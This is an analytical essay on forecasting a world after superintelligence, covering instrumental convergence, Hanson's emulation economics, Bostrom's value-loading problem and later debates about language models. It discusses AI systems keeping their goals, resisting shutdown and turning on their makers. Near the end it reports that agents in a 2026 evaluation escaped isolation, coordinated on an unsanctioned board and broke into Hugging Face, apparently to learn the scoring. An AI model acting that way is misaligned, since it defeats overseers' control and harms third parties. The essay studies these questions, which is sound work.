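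Limits that are only conjectured are less secure than proved ones. For example, Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some problems must take to solve, among recent AI results. Even proved limits often concern only the hardest cases, and approximate solutions can do much better in practice. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Nielsen thought his own constraints were arguably not so interesting, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

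### What competition would force

Economics seems more useful for predicting institutions. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom wrote that if many independent agents compete after the singularity, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. He also suspected that there might not be many such agents.

The reasoning is clearest for minds that can be copied. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* that emulated people could make unlimited copies of themselves. Unless something limited reproduction, he says, a Malthusian situation could quickly arise, with population growing until incomes fell to subsistence.

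Suppose running a copy for a year costs $10,000 and the copy can earn $50,000. Whoever makes another copy gains $40,000 a year, so people keep making them. The copies compete for work, and their wages fall. Copying stays profitable until the wage drops to about $10,000, the cost of running the computer. This argument doesn't depend on what the copies are like or what they enjoy, so it looks independent of the route.

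The argument does depend on cheap copying, though. It works for emulations and for trained software that can replace workers, but an enhanced human takes about twenty years to raise. Parents also don't have as many children as they can afford. Bostrom notes that Malthus's own prediction failed because economies grew faster and populations more slowly than he expected, with fertility falling sharply in rich countries. Evolution might eventually restore population pressure by favouring people who want big families. The Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. But this selection would take many generations, and a society of enhanced humans might change in other ways long before then.

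The number of agents matters even more. Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could limit copying and keep wages high. It could also stop economic growth. In the past, a country that stopped its own growth risked falling behind others that could invade it or force it to reform, but a singleton has no outside competitors.

Competition makes some actions more likely because only one agent has to take them. If each of ten agents has a 90% chance of deciding not to mine the asteroids, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a single agent in charge, it is 90%. So a forecaster who expects some agent to expand into every available niche is assuming that there are many agents and that none of them can stop the rest.

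In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter openly made a similar assumption. He wrote that many of his considerations should hold whatever path the world takes, but then assumed a society of interacting rational software agents. He thought that drugs and genetic engineering probably couldn't lead to a singularity.

Hutter found that even within that society, the consequences for ordinary humans depend on how it grows. If it turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, people outside see something interesting but incomprehensible. If it turns more and more matter into computers, people outside soon have to compete with it for resources, and they probably lose. *F* is much more likely in the second case. We can't tell which case to expect from economics alone, because that depends on whether better computers are cheaper than more computers.

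### Means that suit almost any end

Another argument about how a superintelligence will behave does not assume competition. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, keep their goals from being modified, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals.

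*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines a version of this idea, called instrumental convergence, with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One superintelligence might want to calculate digits of π and another to put a company's logo on the Moon. Both are more likely to succeed if they survive, keep their goals, and have plenty of energy and computers. A forecaster could then predict these intermediate goals without knowing the final one. If the argument works, it is a reason to expect *F* even on routes nobody has thought of.

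Nielsen had already doubted conclusions like this in 1998. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination nor the capacity to dominate every part of other people's lives. Even if Feynman would have achieved more of his aims as President, it doesn't follow that he was likely to seek the office.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, starts from the gap between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what one would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be.

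Gallow then tested the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose desires come from a random draw over all possible desires. Each possible world *W* gets a score *D*(*W*) for how well it satisfies Sia, and the expected value of an act *A* is

$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

where *P_A*(*W*) is the probability that *W* results if Sia does *A*. The draw doesn't favour any world over another. It follows that for any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first, even if one is conquering the Earth and the other is dancing the Macarena.

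Sia's choices still show three biases when there are more than two acts or several stages:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An act with one certain result gets that result's score. An act with four equally likely results gets the average of four scores, and averages stay closer to the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia sees ten prizes one at a time and can take each or wait for the next. If she only cares which prize she gets, taking the first is best only if she likes it more than the other nine, so she waits with a probability of 90%.
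- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose that with her present desires Sia could later choose between two prizes, but with new desires she would be certain to pick the first. Keeping her desires gives her two possible outcomes to choose from instead of one. If the scores of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the best of them is one of those two with a probability of 2/3.

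Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, might even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't know what she will choose afterwards. A bias towards having more choices can also work against survival. If a safe option ends the game and surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, the bias favours roulette. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

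Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended more of the original idea. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing, and it can bring about other outcomes too, so it usually loses nothing by surviving and may gain something. A similar argument applies to free information. Tarsney thinks the argument also gives some support to acquiring money, energy and computing power, though this requires more idealised assumptions.

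The two philosophers reach different results partly because their agents can care about different things. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Sia can also care about how she reaches them, so for her, staying alive and doing nothing isn't equivalent to dying. Both kinds of agent are possible. An enhanced human who would hate to have won by cheating is more like Sia, and a program whose goal depends only on the number of digits it has calculated is more like Tarsney's agents.

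Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. The proof holds for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, for example, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1, compared with at most 5/6 for the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 prefers the second option, which has an expected value of 1/2, compared with at most 1/3 for the first. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

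He argues that this matters less if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal then has reason to take that power, unless the attempt has serious downsides or the agent already expects to do very well without it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, we may be able to predict relatively little from instrumental convergence. The prediction therefore depends on how many superintelligences there are and how far ahead the leader is, and a route-independent prediction was supposed to hold without knowing either.

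Later critics question whether it is realistic to assume that an agent has a single goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power is useful or that they would seek some of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but without knowing its other goals and how much they matter, we can't infer that it will resist being switched off.

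This is a good objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that superintelligences will have scruples. Thorstad's evidence that they might have them comes partly from the behaviour of language models, and much more capable systems may behave differently.

Philosophers dispute even the claim that agents will tend to keep their goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue something it wants. A defender can reply that the agent still has the goal while deciding whether to drop it, and can foresee that dropping it will make success less likely. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions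 what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that existing philosophical accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Instrumental convergence is most reliable as a prediction about a single dominant program that pursues one simple goal without limit. Emulated and enhanced humans would start with the usual human mixture of aims and scruples. Some would seek enormous power, as some people always have, but history alone would lead us to expect that. Random desires are a way of representing our ignorance, and on every listed route, something more specific than a random draw would shape what the superintelligence wants.

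### Every capability in the end

A forecaster can predict what will become possible without guessing what anybody wants. Bostrom conjectured that people or their successors will eventually gain every important technological capability that physics allows, if scientific and technological development doesn't stop. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a version that covers all physically possible capabilities.

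In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt that some technology will ever exist whether they think it is impossible or just a long way off. If it is possible but difficult, he asks whether they think nobody will manage it in two hundred years, or in ten thousand. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone succeeds, the chance of success within five thousand years is over 99%.

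That calculation assumes that research goes on for five thousand years. Let *f* be the annual chance that someone obtains the capability and *s* the annual chance that development stops for good first. If both stay constant and only one can happen in a given year, the chance that anyone ever obtains the capability is

$$\frac{f}{f+s}$$

With *f* and *s* both at 0.1%, this probability is 50%, however long we wait. With *s* at 0.02%, it is 83%. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the condition that development does not cease, and the value of *s* depends on the route. A singleton could end research with one decision, while research among many competing powers would end only if they all stopped or a catastrophe stopped them. Fierce competition might make such a catastrophe more likely.

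As a conditional forecast, the conjecture passes the test fairly well. Emulations, programs and enhanced humans could all carry on research, and one group may eventually try what another neglects. The conjecture could still fail if some capability is physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to reach. It also leaves open when capabilities will arrive and in what order, which matters if a war breaks out after some have arrived but before others.

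A superintelligence might also have a capability and not use it. In a 1998 comment, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Self-replicating probes could do this by settling on a planet, building a factory there, and sending out more probes. At half the speed of light, they could cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in about 200,000 years. The prediction doesn't depend on who sends the probes, but it does require that someone wants to send them and that nobody else can stop it. It would fail if a single dominant system preferred not to expand.

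The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict". He qualifies this in *The Future of Humanity*, where he writes that the expansion might look simple from outside, but the kinds of lives inside the sphere, if any, would depend on initial conditions and on how the civilisation developed.

### The track hypothesis as a halfway case

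Bostrom tried to predict what would be inside the sphere. His track hypothesis is that the world will settle into the end state that the superintelligence's builders would value most. The hypothesis depends on three premises: the builders succeed in passing on their values, the superintelligence keeps those values, and it becomes powerful enough to rearrange the world accordingly. Bostrom joked that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

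The general pattern isn't specific to any technology, but its premises fit some routes better than others. Trained software may end up with values its makers didn't intend. An emulation starts with the values of the person whose brain it copies, and those values may conflict and may change. Enhanced humans' values may also conflict and change, and no builder chose them. If several superintelligences have different values, the world may end up in a compromise or a lasting conflict instead of in any one of Bostrom's end states.

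If all three premises hold, each track fixes its outcome almost completely, and the chance of an outcome is roughly the total probability of the tracks that lead to it. For example, if there are three possible tracks with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and wild forests survive only on the second, the chance that they survive is 0.3. The hypothesis therefore provides only part of a route-independent prediction. It identifies the kind of fact that decides the outcome, but to know that fact we have to know the society that builds the superintelligence.

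A forecaster can predict a feature of the world after superintelligence without knowing the route there if every plausible route leads to that feature. For example, if filling the world with pleasure, knowledge or monuments takes a lot of energy, the forecaster can expect high energy use without knowing which of these the superintelligence's builders value. However, this works only if the forecaster has considered every plausible value. A builder who mainly wanted to leave nature alone might create a superintelligence that used less energy than we do now.

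### Easy and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They think it is relatively easy to see that physics allows something and predict that someone will eventually do it, as people correctly did for aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets, but much harder to predict when. They also consider it easy to predict that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence but hard to predict how, which is another example of Vingean uncertainty.

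A prediction is easy when the details we don't know make almost no difference to it. We can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of hot tea without knowing where each molecule will end up, because practically every arrangement of the molecules leads to that result. So for each prediction that someone calls easy, we have to ask whether the unknown details really make so little difference.

Different routes often lead to the same eventual invention, although people remember the three successful predictions because they succeeded. The book's main prediction, that superintelligence would kill everyone, is much more disputed on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nearly all the goals a superintelligence might end up with would lead it to use resources that humans need to survive. This is a strong form of instrumental convergence, which Gallow and Thorstad reject. Readers who accept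 it can call the prediction easy, but those who don't will think the outcome depends on unknown details of the superintelligence's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares also limit the prediction to superintelligence built with methods and understanding much like today's. They don't make the same prediction about enhanced humans, so even their most confident claim about the world after superintelligence depends on how people get there.

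### Daily life, politics and ownership

The reasons above rule out some dates as too early, but they don't otherwise help us predict when anything will happen. We can't use them to predict whether superintelligences will have rebuilt most of the world's industry within ten years (outcome *E*). They do raise the probability of *F*, mostly because of competition and because energy is useful for many goals, but we can infer very little about how anyone will live from a forecast that the world will use more energy. The energy could run hospitals, or computers on land where people used to grow food.

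Even whether people die may depend on the route. Genewein and colleagues discuss Hutter's picture of a society inside computers, where death might do negligible harm because a perfect backup can replace whoever is lost, whereas a biologically enhanced person has no backup. They also describe a vast collective of nearly identical minds that cooperate closely, and a market of very different specialists who compete. All three societies obey the same physical limits, but life in each would be very different.

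Whatever the route, the speed of light limits how closely one government could control other star systems. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a government on Earth that sent an order there would wait more than eight years for an answer. Any civilisation spread over many stars would have to let local authorities decide most things or give them detailed instructions in advance. This won't affect anybody for a very long time. For the first decades after superintelligence, the main political question is whether there will be one dominant power or several. Forecasters can't use the arguments from competition and instrumental convergence to answer that question, because they have to answer it before they can apply those arguments.

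Economic reasoning can predict that the wages of easily copied workers will fall towards the cost of running them, and that much of the income will then go to whoever owns the computers, the land and the power stations. The prediction about wages is the same whoever the owners are, but most people could become rich without working if every family owns a share of these things, or very poor if one company owns them all.

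## Forecasts written before language models

The claim that easily copied workers will earn little more than it costs to run them is part of a much longer forecast in *The Age of Em*, where Hanson (2016) described a society of brain emulations, or "ems", including their cities, careers, marriages and swearing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared several routes to superintelligence and asked how its builders could keep it under control. Both wrote before anybody had built a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of human text to predict what comes next.

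Language models therefore let us test how much these forecasts depend on the technology that comes before superintelligence. A claim in either book that didn't depend on that technology should look about as likely now as it did when the book was written. For the other claims, we should be able to find the step in the argument that no longer holds, though two books are too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

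In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) agreed that the future is usually hard to foresee because so many other changes may come first. He considered emulation an exception, because its sudden arrival would have "sharp implications" whatever the world was like before. If he was right, a forecaster who knows that cheap emulations have arrived can ignore most of the other changes that preceded them.

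He expected emulations to come first because designing an intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Programmers can move an old program to a new computer without knowing how the program works, if they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, people might copy a brain cell by cell, knowing how each cell responds to its neighbours but not how the whole brain thinks.

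### From one contract lawyer to subsistence wages

Hanson's derivation of low wages starts with a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has to decide whether to allow it.

1. The copy would have all her skills and could practise law immediately. She would keep her own job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would have to find its own.
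2. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. For that, its wages and any money it starts with must cover some minimum standard of living.
3. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, nobody has to give the copy any money. It can borrow the price of its computer, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist.
4. She therefore keeps allowing copies until lawyers' wages have fallen to her minimum.
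5. Most other emulated lawyers may refuse to make copies, but a few willing ones are enough. Wages fall to about the lowest that any one of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of that one person.
6. Trades that no emulation has learned yet follow more slowly. If the wages would cover the cost of learning the trade, somebody will lend a copy the money to learn it.

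Hanson later put the result as a sum, in an interview with Gizmodo. When people can make the computers quickly, the wage *w* for a type of job falls to

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + k$$

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training one emulation for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *k* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The second competitor matters because a lawyer who controlled every copy of herself could limit their number and charge more.

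Suppose the hardware costs $2,000 a year, the training costs $30,000 for each year it stays useful, and *k* is $1,000. With a single trained lawyer, the wage has to be $33,000. With a thousand copies, it has to be only $3,030, because each copy's share of the training falls to $30. Hanson estimated in the book that once a thousand people had been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds were available, nearly all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

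The conclusion depends on assumptions about society. Hanson names two in a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib. Enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with each other. Governments must also not restrict copying. Hanson thought strong global regulation could keep wages up, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

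Hanson also thought high wages would be dangerous. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to create while the market wage is $100. Many people would then be tempted to run stolen copies on hidden computers and torture them into working. He considered letting wages fall a more robust solution than inspecting every object that might contain a computer, because lower wages remove most of the profit from this crime.

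### Which steps need a copied brain

Most of the economics in this derivation would apply to any mind that people can copy cheaply. The steps that require emulations are about what the worker wants and what it can do on its first day.

| Step in the derivation | Does it need emulations? |
|---|---|
| A copy starts with all the original's skills | No |
| Factories can supply computers as fast as employers want workers | No |
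| Many copies share one training cost | No |
| The worker has to agree to copying | Yes |
| The wage must make the worker's life worth living | Yes |
| The first successful copy can do nearly any job a person can | Yes |
| Nobody can improve the worker's design much | Yes |

The owner of a trained program decides how many copies to run and doesn't have to worry about whether their lives are worth living. The fall in price is therefore easier to derive, because it doesn't depend on finding a willing lawyer. Copying programs instead of emulations could also reverse Hanson's prediction about wages. He predicted that their share of the world's income would rise, since emulations would earn wages and do nearly all the work. If programs do the work, their "wages" are rent paid to their owners, and the share going to workers could collapse.

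Hanson's forecast that human wages would fall depends less on how AI is built than anything else in his book. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about human-level AI in general. AI workers may multiply faster than the machines and buildings they work with, which would push wages down. Technological progress might hold wages up for a while by making labour more productive, but land and energy would eventually become the limit. The forecast still assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every job.

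The other two differences affect the transition. Hanson discussed them in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a 2015 proposal to spend three years repeating his analysis for AI built as software. He expected emulations to take over abruptly because a nearly finished emulation is worth very little. Software is useful well before it reaches the human level, so people would have more warning and forecasting would be easier. Companies began selling language models long before the models could replace most workers, which fits his description of software much better.

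But the proposal didn't describe language models very well either. Hanson assumed that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of separate software tools, with costs like those of earlier software, whereas a language model learns to translate, write programs and explain tax law in a single training process. Hanson mentioned the possibility of a more dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds, but didn't plan to analyse that case.

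### Two economists, one route

Objections to *The Age of Em* show how much people still disagree when they accept the same route to the future. On Econlib in 2016, Caplan granted the technology but listed ten weaknesses in the book.

Hanson often reasons that emulations will behave in some way because humans do, yet he also expects most copies to come from a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

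Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, went further in a long review, where he expected employers to drug and alter emulations until they were effectively inhuman. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits mostly exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it would make more sense to adapt them than to throw them out. For example, workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one would miss.

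Hanson's reply is plausible for the first few years, when nobody understands brains well enough to change them much, but it is less convincing once people can run thousands of experiments on copies of the same mind. Neither objection does much to weaken the argument for low wages, since docile workers would accept low pay even more readily than ambitious ones. The objections cast more doubt on the predictions about love, religion and status.

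Hanson and Caplan tried to measure how many of the book's predictions would hold if emulations were robot-like. Caplan explains in *Hanson's Predictions* that Hanson challenged him to choose five pages at random, and he checked the predictions on them. In one passage, Hanson predicted that most emulations would live in a few enormous cities, or perhaps just one, and that nations would merge as a result. On Econlib, Caplan answered that robot-like emulations might lead to free-trade zones but not to national mergers, especially if the whole era lasted only a couple of years. This is a good way to test a forecast, though an independent judge would have made it better.

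They disagreed most about growth. Hanson assumed that the economy would double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. One of his reasons was a 3D printer that could print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also noted that farming and then industry had each made growth many times faster, and that another jump of similar size would make the economy double in between a week and a month.

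Caplan replied that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that something as simple as zoning could stop such growth. Hanson answered, in an exchange that Caplan also posted on Econlib (2016), that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and been wrong both times. Caplan thought that even if emulations arrived, a one-in-a-million chance of the economy doubling every month was a generous estimate. He would have been amazed if emulations had even doubled the growth rate.

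Hanson and Caplan, two economists who knew each other's work well, assumed the same route and still disagreed enormously about *P*(*O* | *r*), the chance of the outcome given that route. Hanson is right that past jumps in growth looked impossible beforehand, but two jumps are a very small sample. Caplan replied that faster growth runs into bottlenecks sooner, which seems a stronger argument against monthly doubling than against, say, yearly doubling.

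Caplan also argued that Hanson had neglected ordinary humans. In the book, humans can no longer earn wages but live comfortably on their investments, much as retirees do today. Hanson hoped that emulations would leave humans alone because both groups would rely on the same laws and banks. Caplan pointed out that emulations live through millennia in one human year. If a hundred generations of them pass in that year and each has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and no guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the emulation era.

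Hanson defended his choice of a single route by claiming expertise on what would happen if cheap emulations were the next huge social change, and less on how likely that was. This is reasonable, because someone has to make the conditional forecasts before anyone can average them. But the defence works only if readers remember the condition, which is hard to do through 400-odd pages of confident detail.

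The book also gives a reason to think that conditions before the transition affect what comes after. Emulation requires cheap computers, good brain scans and accurate models of brain cells. Even on this one route, who ends up rich depends on which of the three is ready last. If computers are last, many people see the change coming and take part in it. If cell models are last, the change surprises everybody and only a few groups are prepared. Hanson adds that the first cities to host emulations and the first people scanned gain an advantage.

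### What Bostrom expected of the builders

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a wider range of routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He thought artificial intelligence would probably get to true superintelligence first, but stressed how uncertain this was.

He assumed that programmers would have to give a machine its goals, and he called the difficulty of doing so the value-loading problem. They couldn't just write "make people happy", because a programming language has no built-in term for happiness. Defining it in code looked hopeless, and a slightly wrong definition could be disastrous. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles.

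Bostrom thought the machine might understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually written. He also argued that a machine too simple to understand human values can't adopt them, but by the time it understands them, it may be clever enough to resist any change to its goals. He discussed several ways around this, including having the machine learn values from evidence, but regarded the problem as unsolved.

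Bostrom thought emulation and biological enhancement would need large programmes, while a small group or even a lone programmer might take the last step to artificial intelligence. He thought states would have strong reasons to watch promising projects and take them over. He discussed at length how a project might keep its machine in a sealed environment and test it before letting it affect the world. But he expected companies to sell ordinary AI in the meantime, in products such as cars and household robots, and warned that its growing reliability might make people trust a superintelligence too readily.

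Developers of language models instead begin by training a network to predict human writing, from which it learns concepts such as happiness, fairness and embarrassment without anyone defining them. They then train it to behave as they want, using human ratings, written principles and automatically graded tasks. Large companies do most of this work and sell the models to the public, who connect them to email accounts, company databases and the internet. A sealed test environment may still be useful during development, but it can't contain a product that millions of people are using.

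The new method changes Bostrom's timing problem most. Language models understood a great deal about human values years before any of them could stop their developers from retraining them, so developers have time to use that understanding. Whether this makes the problem easier depends on whether developers can make a machine's knowledge of human values govern what it does.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

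Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should have become more optimistic about this after the language model GPT-4 came out. He separated three problems that people often run together:

- **Understanding:** the machine knows what humans value.
- **Specifying:** people have a usable function that tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
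- **Caring:** the machine acts on those values.

Barnett's argument was about the second problem, specifying human values. A machine can understand those values but withhold that knowledge or lie about it. GPT-4 answered ethical questions when asked, usually about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and Barnett thought this put it on the way to an adequate solution. He said explicitly that it didn't solve the third problem, and that MIRI had never expected machines to be unable to understand us.

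He cited Yudkowsky's story of a genie to show that MIRI had once considered it difficult to specify what you want. In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building, you wish for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of it. A short wish leaves out most of what you want. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it fairly realistic for fictional AI. A language model asked to fill a cauldron would normally stop when it was full.

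Soares and others replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care about human values. Soares recalled people assuming that a machine would read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports Soares. It cites Bostrom's book for the point that working out the intended goals isn't enough, because the system must also be built to pursue them. But the same document calls writing out human intentions in full "implausible if not impossible" and proposes that machines should learn them instead. MIRI seems to have thought that both problems were hard, which is what Barnett claimed.

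Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded more directly that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at general science. They were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, and the order matters because nobody could have used AI's language ability to help specify anything if it had come last.

Barnett's second problem can't be completely separated from the third, however, because people who consult a function by asking a machine can rely on the answers only if the machine is honest. GPT-4 had little reason or ability to mislead its users about ethics in general, but a much more capable system with other goals might have both.

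A judge is also less reliable when a system optimises against it than when someone consults it. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of plans. A person who asks it about ten plans will probably get ten correct answers. A superintelligence that searches a million plans for the one with the highest score will come across about a thousand that the judge gets wrong, and some of those may score higher than any good plan. Writers on alignment worried about such extreme solutions, which they called "edge instantiation", long before language models. GPT-4's sensible responses to everyday requests are weak evidence of how well it would judge these solutions.

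A year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He argued that many people around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what the user meant. This is true and important, but we can't infer from it what the models will do when training has rewarded something other than what the user meant.

Experiments have since shown that moral knowledge can affect a model's conduct if developers train the model in the right way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases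 like those in the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits.

Both sides can find support in these results. Before the training, the models misbehaved even though they presumably understood ethics well enough to give decent advice, so understanding was not enough to make them behave well. Yet people could use that understanding to improve the models' behaviour in situations quite unlike the training, which would have been impossible with a machine that had no concept of ethics. The failure of the more direct method also shows how easily a good score can mislead developers about what a model has learned.

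A much worse case came two months later, in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

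Agents capable of this very probably knew that their developers would object, which favours the view that caring is the difficult part. But the agents' apparent interest in scoring also resembles the older problem of specifying goals, because a score is an explicit stand-in for what developers want, and it leaves things out. Language models understand requests well enough that people mostly no longer have to write goals into the instructions. Developers still write something like goals into the tests and rewards they use in training, however, and the trouble may come from those.

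### Which claims survived

The table sorts the main claims by how they look in December 2026. "Irrelevant" means that the condition a claim depended on has not been met, which does not show that the claim was wrong.

| Older claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence will get ahead of the other routes (Bostrom) | Confirmed so far | Nobody has emulated a human brain or enhanced one to a comparable degree |
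| Many copies will share one training cost (Hanson) | Confirmed | Companies train a model once and run it for all their customers |
| Software will be valuable well before it reaches the human level (Hanson, 2015) | Confirmed | Companies sold language models long before they could replace most workers |
| A machine can know what its makers want and do something else (Bostrom) | Confirmed on a small scale | The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case here |
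| Other AI will be less than halfway to the human level when emulations arrive (Hanson) | Refuted | AI proves theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and there are still no emulations |
| Getting a machine to state ordinary human judgements will be very hard (attributed to MIRI by Barnett) | Refuted for everyday cases | Language models do it on request |
| Nearly all wages will fall to about the cost of hardware (Hanson) | Untested | AI can't yet replace people in nearly every job |
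| The economy will double every month (Hanson) | Untested | It requires workers that factories can mass-produce for every kind of job |
| A machine will cooperate while weak and turn on its makers once strong (Bostrom) | Untested | No system has been strong enough to win such a conflict |
| Copies of the same person will form the main social and political groups (Hanson) | Irrelevant | There are no copied people |
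| Builders can keep the first powerful systems sealed off from the public (Bostrom, as one option) | Irrelevant to models on sale | Their customers connect them to the internet |

Hanson got the order wrong because he asked experts the wrong question, or perhaps because he trusted their answer too much. In a talk about the book, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human abilities in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10%, with no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. This estimate assumes that each speciality will continue separately at its old pace, but one method then transformed many of them at once.

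People may still emulate brains, perhaps with the help of AI. Hanson still speaks on the subject, and the Foresight Institute lists a 2026 recording of his talk *The Age of EM*. But emulations that arrive now would enter a different world from the one in his book, where they find work easily because other software is far less capable. Hanson expected that gap to last for a substantial period. If capable software is already doing the work, employers may have little use for an emulated lawyer, however cheap she is. She might not earn enough to cover the cost of her hardware, and then there would be no reason to make more copies of her.

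## Forecasts built one year at a time

Hanson's forecast left out most of the years between his own time and the first emulation. Some forecasters try to fill in the intervening years. They describe next year, treat that description as fact, use it to describe the following year, and continue until they reach superintelligence. By then they have a full set of prerequisites, down to which company is ahead and which government has stolen its software. But they have described only one possible starting world in detail, instead of averaging over all of them.

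### Five years from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used this method in *What 2026 looks like*. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true and wrote a history of 2023, and so on up to 2026. His standard was that he should know of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible.

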